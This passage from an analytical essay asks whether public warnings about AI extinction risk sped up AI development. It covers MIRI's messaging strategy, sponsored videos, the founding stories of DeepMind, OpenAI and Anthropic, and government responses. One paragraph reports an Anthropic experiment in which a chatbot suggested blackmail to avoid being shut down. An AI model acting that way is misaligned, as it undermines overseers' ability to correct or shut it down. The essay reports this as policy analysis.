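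Readers of the essay raised similar doubts. One wrote that friends and family thought they were crazy whenever they tried to explain the danger, and asked Grace to write the accessible account she had said she could write. Another thought public concern about AI was weaker than concern about climate change and nuclear war, which had not ended fossil fuels or nuclear arsenals. In the same year, LessWrong users had mostly rejected a separate proposal to put more effort into "buying time", because they expected that people would do outreach badly and that bad outreach would backfire. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, recounts this rejection and says it was probably reasonable given the evidence at the time.

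Then ChatGPT made the subject hard to avoid. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked all AI labs to pause. That request fits the view that AI endangers whoever builds it, since someone who feared only rivals would want only the rivals to pause. The letter also implied that AI was powerful enough that systems just beyond GPT-4 might be too dangerous to build without a pause.

The extinction statement of the same year is a risk message that could refer to either kind of danger, because it doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction. Extinction would kill the builders too, but the comparison with nuclear war brings hostile states to mind. Even someone determined to build AI first could sign the statement without embarrassment, since it included no request to stop building AI. The heads of three leading AI companies signed it.

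In March 2023, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. MIRI reported that the article was the magazine's highest-traffic page for a week and that MIRI staff were surprised by how reasonably non-specialists responded. Later that year, Senate leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a doomsday scenario. MIRI was also losing hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, so it put policy and communications ahead of research. It thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

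### Naming extinction

MIRI's goal became to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. In 2024, its communications manager gave three reasons for saying so bluntly. The first was that many other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but offered "the watered-down version of the message" in public. The second was that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. The third, which she thought was probably the most important, was that only the full message would persuade governments to do something so drastic.

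MIRI wants policymakers to understand that building misaligned AI smarter than people "will kill everyone, including their children". This is the strongest form of danger to the builder, because the country that builds such an AI first gains no advantage. The message also works against the "saviour premium", the extra reason to race that listeners have if they trust themselves to be more careful than their rivals. Being careful doesn't help much if nobody knows how to control such a system.

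MIRI especially hoped to reach policy advisers with national security experience, who belong to the audience Karnofsky worried about most. It hoped that some of them would be good at thinking carefully about risk. MIRI's communications manager accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it to meetings, but she didn't discuss whether they might be impressed by AI's power and join the race.

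Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed with its new priorities. She wrote that MIRI should still put substantial effort into research, and that strong technical arguments aimed at regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at the labs were needed more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader of MIRI's plans worried that if alignment research appeared to make progress, even if the progress was fake, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. The reader still thought MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong.

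In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title alone is a warning about danger to the builder, because "anyone" includes the reader's own country and favourite company. A reader who believed it would not conclude that America should build superintelligence before China does.

Some people had advised advocates to hide their fear of superintelligence and talk about lost jobs, chatbots that help terrorists make biological weapons, or the water that data centres use. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, gives four reasons for rejecting this advice:

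1. It is dishonest, and listeners notice. An advocate's arguments about a problem he considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong, so people decide that he is either confused or hiding something.
2. It is probably unnecessary. Soares describes dinners at which people "concerned about AI" brought up terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was much more afraid of superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly within three years.
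3. It produces the wrong remedies. Rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop companies from building superintelligence.
4. It takes too long. There may not be time to lead people from familiar worries to extinction over many years.

The stories about officials are encouraging for advocates, but they show only that some politicians take the danger seriously. An official who expects superintelligence within three years could back either a treaty or a crash programme to make sure his own country controls it. Soares acknowledges that the officials who agreed with him in Washington couldn't solve the problem unless many more people joined them. His account also comes from his own meetings, where officials who found him unpersuasive may not have said so.

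His argument about honesty is a problem for the advice to avoid importance messages. An advocate who believes that superintelligence may be only a few years away, but talks only about chatbots spreading falsehoods, is leaving out the main reason he is worried, which is less than candid, though not a lie. Soares tells readers that, according to the heads of AI labs, AI could outperform human researchers within one to four years. That is about as strong an importance message as anyone could send.

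MIRI's communications plan adds that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic because of the good it could do. So even the bluntest warnings include the claim that the potential benefits are enormous. Whether these warnings slow AI development depends on whether people also believe that anyone who tries to build such AI now will almost certainly die.

Supporting the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence required less belief than accepting the book's argument. The ban would last only until there is agreement on safety, so a person who thinks catastrophe is merely possible could support it. The call still implies that AI is important, because a ban makes sense only if superintelligence might be possible. But it makes no exception for a friendly country or a careful company, so it belongs with the messages that AI endangers whoever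 builds it. Someone who intends to build superintelligence first would find it awkward to sign, unlike the extinction statement.

### Paid creators and everyday fears

By 2026 some advocates were paying for the kind of mass communication that Karnofsky had been wary of, because it reached far more people than their own channels did. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI, a British campaign group, received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make with it reached 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored reached 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to develop content about AI safety, and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship trained experienced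 creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of what they posted in that time was about AI's effects on society.

Many of the messages are about death. One ControlAI collaboration is a video titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", without specifying whose AI might do the killing. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, says he tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die". His "we" includes the people building AI, so he at least suggests that they are in danger too.

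The pursuit of attention also influences which details people hear. The YouTuber Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then found a detail in Anthropic's research paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. A chatbot that turns on its makers is an example of danger to the builder, but people who see only the title may not learn that this happened in an experiment.

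The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that some of the sponsored videos are mostly about how quickly AI is improving. Such videos are importance messages unless they explain why that is dangerous, even when a safety group pays for them. The creators don't always share the sponsor's fears, either. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, took ControlAI's sponsorship but said he leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A fan who agrees with Green about the danger and accepts the video's account of AI's power is in much the same position as Karnofsky's friend.

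Other campaigners want to start with the problems people already have. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants advocates to join parents who are worried about their children, and neighbours who are fighting data centres. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First argues that Congress will pass laws about AI in any case, and that whoever is organised will shape them. He thinks wealthy men in San Francisco talking about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest.

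These campaigners care about building a coalition, but their approach may also help by not advertising AI's power. A parent can believe that a chatbot is bad for children without believing that AI is about to become immensely powerful, so the complaint gives an investor or a defence ministry little reason to build more AI. The same is true of complaints about a data centre's water use. Warnings about job losses, however, can attract investors as well as frighten workers, because AI that can replace an accountant is valuable to anyone who employs accountants.

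The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would drop extinction from its demands, and that popular causes don't necessarily make good policy. Soares objects that rules for everyday harms do not reduce the danger of superintelligence. These objections are serious if the aim is to make AI safe, but they matter less if the aim is only to slow it down, because a ban on new data centres would obstruct development even if everyone who voted for it did so because of electricity bills.

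### The case against silence

The head of CeSIA estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have still never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He says at least a third of those he has met at international forums didn't know that serious people see a big problem. Because his organisation works to warn policymakers about these risks, he tells readers to discount his views.

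His other evidence, which is easier to check, comes from 1,534 written submissions that organisations sent to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. He searched them for exact words and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Searching for exact words undercounts a concern, and he later added that about 7% of the submissions raised something like loss of control. Fewer than 1% discussed extinction or anything comparable.

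Some of this silence was deliberate. Around ten organisations, most of which had already signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, prepared a joint submission to another consultation. They named no specific risk because they feared officials who disagreed about the risk would ignore the rest of the submission. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own version, but it had also removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now considers a mistake. Many advocates were evidently still avoiding the subject in 2026, mainly so that officials would keep listening.

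When AI safety advocates stay quiet, other people still talk about AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a count of 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Transformer similarly argues that quiet advocates left a vacuum for lobbyists and populists to fill. If officials will hear how valuable AI is from the companies selling it anyway, an advocate's silence only keeps them from hearing about the risks.

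This argument is strongest for officials who already expect AI to become extremely powerful, and many of the policymakers CeSIA meets don't. Its head lists five ideas he would most like them to understand. The first three are that superintelligence is a real possibility, that it may be only a few years away, and that the companies can't control it. This order goes wrong in Karnofsky's story, and a minister who leaves after the second idea has heard only about AI's importance. Some officials may have heard these claims and rejected them. The policy writer Dean Ball found that people in global policy circles consider it slightly discrediting to talk about powerful AI, because they see AGI as an American imperialist idea.

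The essay addresses the danger of backfire, citing the researcher Richard Ngo, who argues that awareness campaigns without concrete proposals push people towards racing and founding new labs. CeSIA's head partly agrees, but thinks the main mistake is to raise awareness without asking for anything, and that advocates now have specific requests to make, such as enforcement of the European Union's rules for AI companies. A specific request helps an official who wants to act on a warning, but it does less to restrain one who has decided that his country needs to win, since he can decline the request and still believe that AI is powerful.

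Another reply to Ngo, on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, is that quiet work carries similar risks. Technical safety research might achieve too little while drawing more talented people into making AI more capable. If so, advocates can't avoid speeding AI up by staying out of public debate. They have to compare the risks of speaking publicly with those of working quietly, and neither side of this exchange measures them.

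A commenter on *We can prevent progress*, a later essay by Grace, thinks the problem is largely solving itself, because public awareness is already high and rises as AI's dangers become obvious. This may be true of the public but not of the officials CeSIA meets.

CeSIA's head also wants advocates to speak to people who work at AI companies. The companies' chief executives have remarkable access to heads of state, and employees can press the executives to be more candid by signing public statements, dissenting on the record or resigning. In July 2026, the month his essay appeared, AI company employees published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The title is about how fast the most advanced AI should develop. It doesn't mention AI's value or any rival, so it is less like a message about AI's importance or about danger from rivals than most earlier slogans were.

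A call for restraint is unlikely to make people who already build AI more enthusiastic about it, but outsiders may react differently. An investor who learns that a company's engineers are alarmed by what they are making might become more cautious, or might see their alarm as unusually good evidence that the technology works. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace two months after the letter, but the timing doesn't show that the letter changed his mind.

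## Whether warnings helped to create the leading AI companies

Landau-Taylor (2025), a critic of the AI safety movement who studies industrial economics at the research firm Bismarck Analysis, argues that alarm about AI has drawn in founders and investors. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in Palladium magazine in January 2025, he argues that AI safety advocates spread the belief that superintelligent AI is achievable and supremely powerful, which inspired people to create OpenAI and other leading labs. He compares the advocates to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal-burning power plants.

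### The charge

According to Landau-Taylor, advocates inspired the companies' founders with their arguments, introduced founders to investors at their events, and sent talented researchers to the labs, and some invested their own money. He also says that leaders of effective altruism invited heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at their conferences from 2015, and that leading advocates did not begin to criticise the labs in public until 2022.

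Inspiration is the only effect Landau-Taylor describes that came from what advocates said. A rich enthusiast who had never warned anyone could have held the same conferences and provided the same funding. Choosing words more carefully would not have prevented the introductions, so some of these effects have no bearing on whether advocates should talk about risk or importance.

He also says that people foresaw the problem. In 2013, as the campaign to raise awareness was taking off, he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI at the time, why they expected it to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both already knew the argument and agreed that this could well happen. Neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm, and neither seemed very interested in the question.

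This account is one man's memory, twelve years later, of conversations with people he now opposes. It is plausible, since Bostrom had written about attention hazards two years before those conversations. But the forecast they discussed was only partly right. Landau-Taylor admits he and others had imagined a race like the Space Race, against credible foreign projects, rather than American companies competing for profit.

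He doesn't share the advocates' fears. He sees no good reason to think AGI is near, and he thinks delay could do harm because American institutions are getting worse. So he accuses advocates of failing by their own standards, and he expects them to fail again by persuading the US government to fund military AI. Because he is a critic, his account of the companies needs checking against what founders, investors and advocates have said.

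### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Landau-Taylor says DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and met one of DeepMind's founders at an institute event.

Two of the advocates, Yudkowsky and Soares, confirm this in their 2025 book. They write that the institute introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference it organised, and they count this among the effects of their work that they regard with "ambivalence or regret". Their account is more credible because people rarely invent stories that embarrass them. Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind to Thiel.

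Landau-Taylor is less accurate when he calls Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety groups, a "critical early investor" in DeepMind. The money did come from the movement's circle, but "critical" seems too strong. Tallinn has said he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round. His investment fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Thiel probably heard a message about AI's importance, since the Singularity Institute's conferences were never only about its risk. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and the field had close ties to techno-utopianism until about 2012. An investor at one of these conferences would have learned that superintelligence might be the most important invention in history and that it could go badly wrong.

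A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. None of these reasons concerns AI's danger. Gizmodo reports that in lectures many years later, Thiel said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Those remarks don't show what he believed in 2010, but it seems unlikely that he invested out of fear.

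Hassabis did not need the movement to interest him in AI. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) write in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* that he has focused on AI since he was young, aiming to use it to solve problems in science. In an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the host summed up DeepMind's original vision as solving intelligence and then solving everything else. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd.

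Yudkowsky had more influence on another of DeepMind's founders, according to Hagey. This was presumably Legg, who in a 2011 interview on LessWrong called AI his number one risk for the century. Legg was building AI even though he understood that it could endanger whoever built it.

The danger did affect how DeepMind's founders planned to build AI. Hassabis believed that AI would be safest if a single project developed it, and he imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre. He was trying to prevent a race by leading the only team, which is the reasoning behind the "saviour premium". The plan might have slowed AI down if everyone had joined him, but it depended on other ambitious people agreeing that he should be in charge.

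### OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, tried to buy it in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity, but Google bought it instead. The *Book review* suggests that Musk may himself have prompted Google's interest by bragging about his investment to Google co-founder Larry Page.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Landau-Taylor says Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, signed an open letter there about the importance of AI safety and helped found OpenAI within months. *Timeline of AI safety* also dates the conference, the letter and OpenAI's founding to 2015. It gives less support to his claim that Open Philanthropy funded the institute, at least for that conference, because the institute began in 2014 and Open Philanthropy did not make AI a focus until 2016.

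The founders' own writing is better evidence of their motives than the order of events, which doesn't prove that the conference led to the company. Early in 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became evidence in Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's direction.

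Altman had heard warnings that AI was dangerous to whoever built it, but he came to see the danger as coming from a rival. His conclusion changed because he believed that nobody could stop AI. As in the simple models, a worse disaster does not deter someone who is sure that his rival will go ahead. To get a different result, an advocate would have had to convince Altman that Google could be stopped, or that a second lab would add to the danger.

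Musk's motives were more personal. He often said he was afraid of a big corporation controlling AI, and he reacted strongly when Page told him it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. He was also still bitter that DeepMind had turned him down. Mallaby thinks that if Musk couldn't be the one to build AI, he wanted nobody to. That's unlikely, since Musk started another lab.

News of DeepMind's progress also contributed to OpenAI's founding. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and heard the lab's plans. Mallaby writes that they then used what they had heard to double-cross Hassabis. This account is close to Hassabis's own, and Musk would probably describe it differently. Hagey adds that conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea for OpenAI. The safety meeting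 may therefore have done more to encourage a rival than any public warning, because Musk and Hoffman learned there how far ahead DeepMind was.

Other influences on Altman had little to do with AI safety. Hagey reports that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation pushed Altman towards "hard tech", including AI, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Without any talk of danger, Altman might still have backed an AI company, but he seems less likely to have founded a nonprofit to keep AI out of Google's hands.

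By 2022 OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to hurry. On 1 October that year, Altman emailed the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", because it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Willison (2026) reprints the passage, which came out in Musk v. Altman. Making it harder for new competitors to get funding would protect OpenAI's business, even if a generous reader could also call it cautious to discourage other releases.

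### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

Critics of the movement often cite a post that Altman made on 3 February 2023 (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

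The claim about DeepMind's funding is well supported. The claim about interest in AGI is Altman's testimony about himself and people he knew, and it seems to describe a message about AI's importance. He doesn't explain how Yudkowsky affected the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky may have convinced the founders that AGI was possible, frightened them about who might build it, or both. Altman's 2015 email suggests that fear played some part.

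Altman's "more than anyone else" is an opinion, and a strange one if it ranks Yudkowsky above the people who invented the technology. Altman also had reasons to exaggerate. Yudkowsky had been criticising him in public, and Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up AGI. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) says this could be read as trolling. It also reports that Yudkowsky cried alone late at night after OpenAI was created.

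Altman already believed AI was dangerous. Two months before the post, he had written that there would be "scary moments" on the way to AGI, but that the upsides could be so amazing that the challenges were well worth overcoming. Someone with those beliefs wouldn't necessarily have stopped if advocates had said more about AI's danger and less about its power.

His recollections of 2014 help explain how a small group could have had so much influence. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was", he told Bloomberg, as Fortune (2025) reports. He said people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. When a goal is disreputable, a few people who take it seriously can provide encouragement and money that nobody else will. His account seems to conflict with Thiel's view that DeepMind was already too mainstream in 2012, but investors may have warmed to AI while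 researchers were still embarrassed by talk of matching human intelligence.

### Anthropic

Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with several others who had left OpenAI. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 interview that their group had believed AI models would keep getting better with more computing power, perhaps with almost no limit. He said they had also believed that the models needed alignment or safety as well as scale.

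The founders therefore had in mind both that AI was important and that it could endanger whoever built it. The first idea came partly from the movement and partly from their own experience of helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and watching the models improve. Landau-Taylor says they used the movement's ideas about alignment to justify leaving.

Anthropic's founders also distrusted the people in charge of OpenAI. Willison quotes a November 2023 newspaper report that the senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to OpenAI's board with other researchers to try to push Altman out, and that they left after they failed, according to three people familiar with the matter. This distrust presumably came from working with Altman, and public warnings can't explain it. But someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic has more reason than an ordinary employee to care who runs an AI company.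 In this respect the founders resembled Musk and Altman in 2015, who had not wanted to leave AI to Google.

The link between warnings and investment is clearer for Anthropic than for DeepMind. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. The next year, people from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister firm led a much larger round. Landau-Taylor puts FTX's investment at $500 million, and notes that its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's second-largest donor until his arrest for fraud. Investors who cared about AI safety presumably hoped that a careful lab would be better than the alternatives.

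This is evidence against the claim that risk messages don't speed AI up. Unlike Karnofsky's friend, Anthropic's founders understood the danger well, and it was one of their reasons for starting the company. Presenting the topics in a different order or giving more detail about misalignment would not have changed their minds, though an argument that even a careful lab makes the race worse might have.

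Anthropic may also have made OpenAI hurry before Anthropic had released any product. The *Book review* says that OpenAI launched ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic, which had already made a similar product, was about to release it. If that is right, a company founded out of concern for safety helped to hasten the release of the product that set off the race of 2023, even though it was holding its own product back.

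Willison quotes another account of the launch, from Forbes. OpenAI's staff were unimpressed with the chatbot, and the company had shelved it to work on more specialised tools. It reversed that decision in November 2022, after those tools failed to catch on internally and products like Stable Diffusion had set off rapid growth in the field. Stable Diffusion is an image generator from Stability AI, the company Altman had mentioned to his board a month earlier. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have been worried about both competitors, but the launch depended less on Anthropic to the extent that Stability's success prompted it.

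### What would have happened without the warnings

Much of the technology came from people the movement had not helped or influenced. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than its competitors. They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. AlexNet convinced many researchers that deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on examples, would work if the networks had enough data and computing power. Google had already started a deep learning team, Google Brain, in 2011. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that ChatGPT is based on.

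Warnings had little to do with why these people worked on AI. Mallaby recounts that Hinton told Bostrom he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Hassabis says in an interview transcribed by Versolexis that about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry came from Google Brain, Google Research or DeepMind. He runs the company that combined these groups, so he may overstate its contribution, and he doesn't say how much came from DeepMind alone. But two of the three groups developed inside Google, which had plenty of money to fund them without an introduction from Yudkowsky.

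The falling price of computing makes it less likely that the movement's money was essential. Altman cites Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. As a rough illustration, suppose that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles at this rate, and that a lab loses a share s of its budget which nobody replaces. The lab would reach the same amount of computing 18 × log₂(1/(1 − s)) months later. The delay would be about seven months if it lost a quarter of its money, 18 months if it lost half, and about five years if it lost nine-tenths.

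These estimates probably overstate the delay for an established lab, since better algorithms also reduce the computing the lab needs and other investors may replace the lost money. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. By then, losing the movement's money would have made little difference. But a new company that can't find its first investor may never exist, and the formula doesn't account for this. Thiel provided this kind of early money in 2010, when few others would have taken the risk.

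After DeepMind was established, several rich buyers wanted it. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because, in his view, Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. So in 2014 one of the world's richest technology companies was ready to buy an AI lab even though its leader didn't believe that AI would change everything. Facebook would still have spent money on AI, though it might have spent less than people who did believe this.

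OpenAI is more likely than DeepMind to have sped AI up. OpenAI admired engineers and bet on making models bigger, while Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind dismissed its work as "all brute force and no intelligence". In about 2019, DeepMind underestimated how much models would gain from size, and it fell behind for a while. AI companies were also fairly cautious about releasing new models until ChatGPT. Google had invented the transformer, but might have taken longer to build very large language models or to offer one to the public if OpenAI hadn't existed.

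Nobody knows how much longer it would have taken. Sutskever would presumably have stayed at Google, where he might have made the same bet with more computing power. Stability or Facebook might have released a popular chatbot a year or two later. In an online argument about Open Philanthropy's grant, one participant guessed that people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He said that most people he talked to thought the effect was smaller, and he considered the grant money much less important than the people. Nobody has measured the effect of these people, and others with similar skills might have taken their jobs instead.

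### Whether investment followed the warnings

If warnings attract investors on a large scale, investment should rise after prominent warnings. The first big wave of warnings came in 2014 and 2015, with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, statements by Musk and Stephen Hawking, and the Puerto Rico letter. But Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book came out, and Facebook and Musk had also wanted to buy it. Companies had been competing for AI researchers since AlexNet, so a further rise in AI investment after 2015 would not show that the warnings caused it.

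The warnings of 2023 came too late to have started the race they are sometimes blamed for. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. John Schulman, one of its creators, said he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular. Microsoft announced a new investment of several billion dollars in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the open letter calling for a pause. About five months after ChatGPT's launch, Hassabis was talking about a competitor's product, not extinction, when he told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on his lawn.

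The pattern of investment in 2023 also points to ChatGPT. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold that year to about $25 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole fell. A general belief that AI was about to become immensely powerful would more likely have increased both. Investors seem to have been trying to repeat ChatGPT's success. Some may also have found the talk of extinction exciting, but the timing doesn't suggest that this made much difference.

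It is harder to rule out that the warnings of 2014 and 2015 sped up AI development. If they helped lead to OpenAI's founding, then ChatGPT is partly a result of them, and a surge of investment after ChatGPT is not evidence that they had no effect. Warnings that influenced only a few founders wouldn't have shown up in the investment figures for 2015, when OpenAI was tiny, but could have shown up eight years later, when other companies were copying what those founders had made. Total investment figures can't show whether the warnings contributed, because the same surge would have occurred if Altman and Musk had started OpenAI for other reasons.

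The founding stories are better evidence of people's motives and of who introduced whom than of how the warnings affected the timing of AI development. The emails show what Altman told Musk he was afraid of, and Yudkowsky and Soares confirm who introduced DeepMind to its funder. But no number of such stories can show when ChatGPT would have appeared if the people in them had never heard of AI risk. The stories are also a biased sample, because historians write about people who heard the warnings and founded famous companies, and rarely about an engineer who heard the same warnings and went to work on something else.

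### More time or more people working on the danger

Karnofsky explains in a footnote on Cold Takes why he thinks a world without the warnings would be worse, even if it had more time. He pictures that world as having "close to zero awareness of — or community around — major risks" from advanced AI, and he thinks a decent-sized community can reduce the risks in many ways.

This reply accepts that the warnings may have sped AI up and addresses whether the trade was worth making. It also compares everything advocates did with doing nothing. Landau-Taylor mainly objects to persuading technology entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future, and advocates could have done less of that while still recruiting researchers to work on safety. But they would have had to tell those researchers why the work mattered, and some of the people they told would probably have gone to build AI.

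Karnofsky has made a similar argument about OpenAI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but that OpenAI is probably much more interested in the risks than the company he guesses would otherwise exist in its place. Open Philanthropy's grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board so that the funder could help with governance at an early stage, and Karnofsky took that seat. He has since joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Because of these ties, he knows the companies better than most of their critics do, but he also has more reason than most to think well of them.

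The influence that the board seat gave did not last. According to Landau-Taylor, Helen Toner took over the seat from Karnofsky, and she took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. The people whom the warnings brought into AI safety have not always slowed AI down. Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that alignment techniques have arguably been crucial to making AI useful enough to sell, so safety research can speed AI up regardless of what advocates say in public.

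Even so, extra years are worth much less if nobody uses them to make AI safer. In the world Karnofsky imagines, Google would still have had its researchers, the transformer and chips that got cheaper every year, but hardly anyone would have been asking what could go wrong with AI.

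## How governments have responded to each message

Karnofsky worries most about officials as an audience, because a government can affect the speed of AI development more than any founder or investor can. It can fund a crash programme or forbid one. Two writers predicted which a government would choose once it took advanced AI seriously, and by December 2026 there was enough of a record to check their predictions.

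### Two predictions

Landau-Taylor thinks advocates are repeating with governments the mistake he accuses them of making with technology founders. They hope to get the US government to slow or halt AI by convincing it that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies. In January 2025, he predicted that the government would instead drive AI research and development for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology for a hundred years. He expected the research to move from companies to the government, most likely to the military, with many of the same people doing it.

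The forecast combines several claims, and some could be right without the others. The US government might spend heavily on AI without taking the research away from companies, or take control of AI without speeding up its development. The forecast also applies only to a government that accepts the advocates' case, so the actions of one that never did would not disprove the forecast.

Gideon Futerman, a researcher who wants AI development to slow down, is more hopeful about a government that is thoroughly convinced. His 2025 model ranks governments by how "awake" they are to AGI. A very awake government knows that superintelligence may be possible and makes it a priority. It also understands that the first country to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could resist it. Futerman admits that awakeness is a confused concept, because it reduces many factors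 to one.

He expects the best policies from governments that are very awake to AGI, and some useful ones from governments that are barely awake to it. He calls the stage in between the "AGI awakeness valley of doom", where officials understand AI's power well enough to want it first but don't understand its danger well enough to stop.

The valley exists because of *securitisation*, the presentation of an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. When leaders succeed in this, the issue tends to override other concerns, as the war on terror overrode civil liberties. They can also fail, as they did with COVID in parts of the United States, where people worried more about the economy. With AI, the effect depends largely on which threat leaders name. Officials will want to race if the threat is China, even if they accept that AI could be catastrophic, but they have a reason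 to stop if the threat is AI itself.

Futerman describes three routes by which a government might slow AI down:

- *General worries.* People fear for their jobs, their children or their privacy, and politicians respond with rules that burden AI companies. Nobody in office has to believe in superintelligence. This works only while security arguments are too weak to override the complaints, and the rules might restrict products while companies go on developing more powerful systems in private.
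- *Existential risk.* Officials come to see AI itself as the threat. A few worried people with some influence can achieve a little this way in a government that is barely awake. Ambitious measures, such as a treaty with China, require fear of AI to overcome fear of China.
- *National security.* Officials fully accept how powerful superintelligence would be, and conclude that any attempt to build it, including their own, would endanger their country.

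Futerman's model is harder to test than Landau-Taylor's forecast. Awakeness has no scale, so a defender of the model can describe any government that races as half-awake and any government that slows down as being on one side of the valley or the other. But the model is more definite about messages, predicting that officials who fear China will race and officials who fear AI will hold back.

### Britain and the American states

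Britain in 2023 is the clearest case of a national government that was warned about AI's dangers. In May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of three AI companies, who signed the extinction statement a few days later. In October he told the public that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. The next week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

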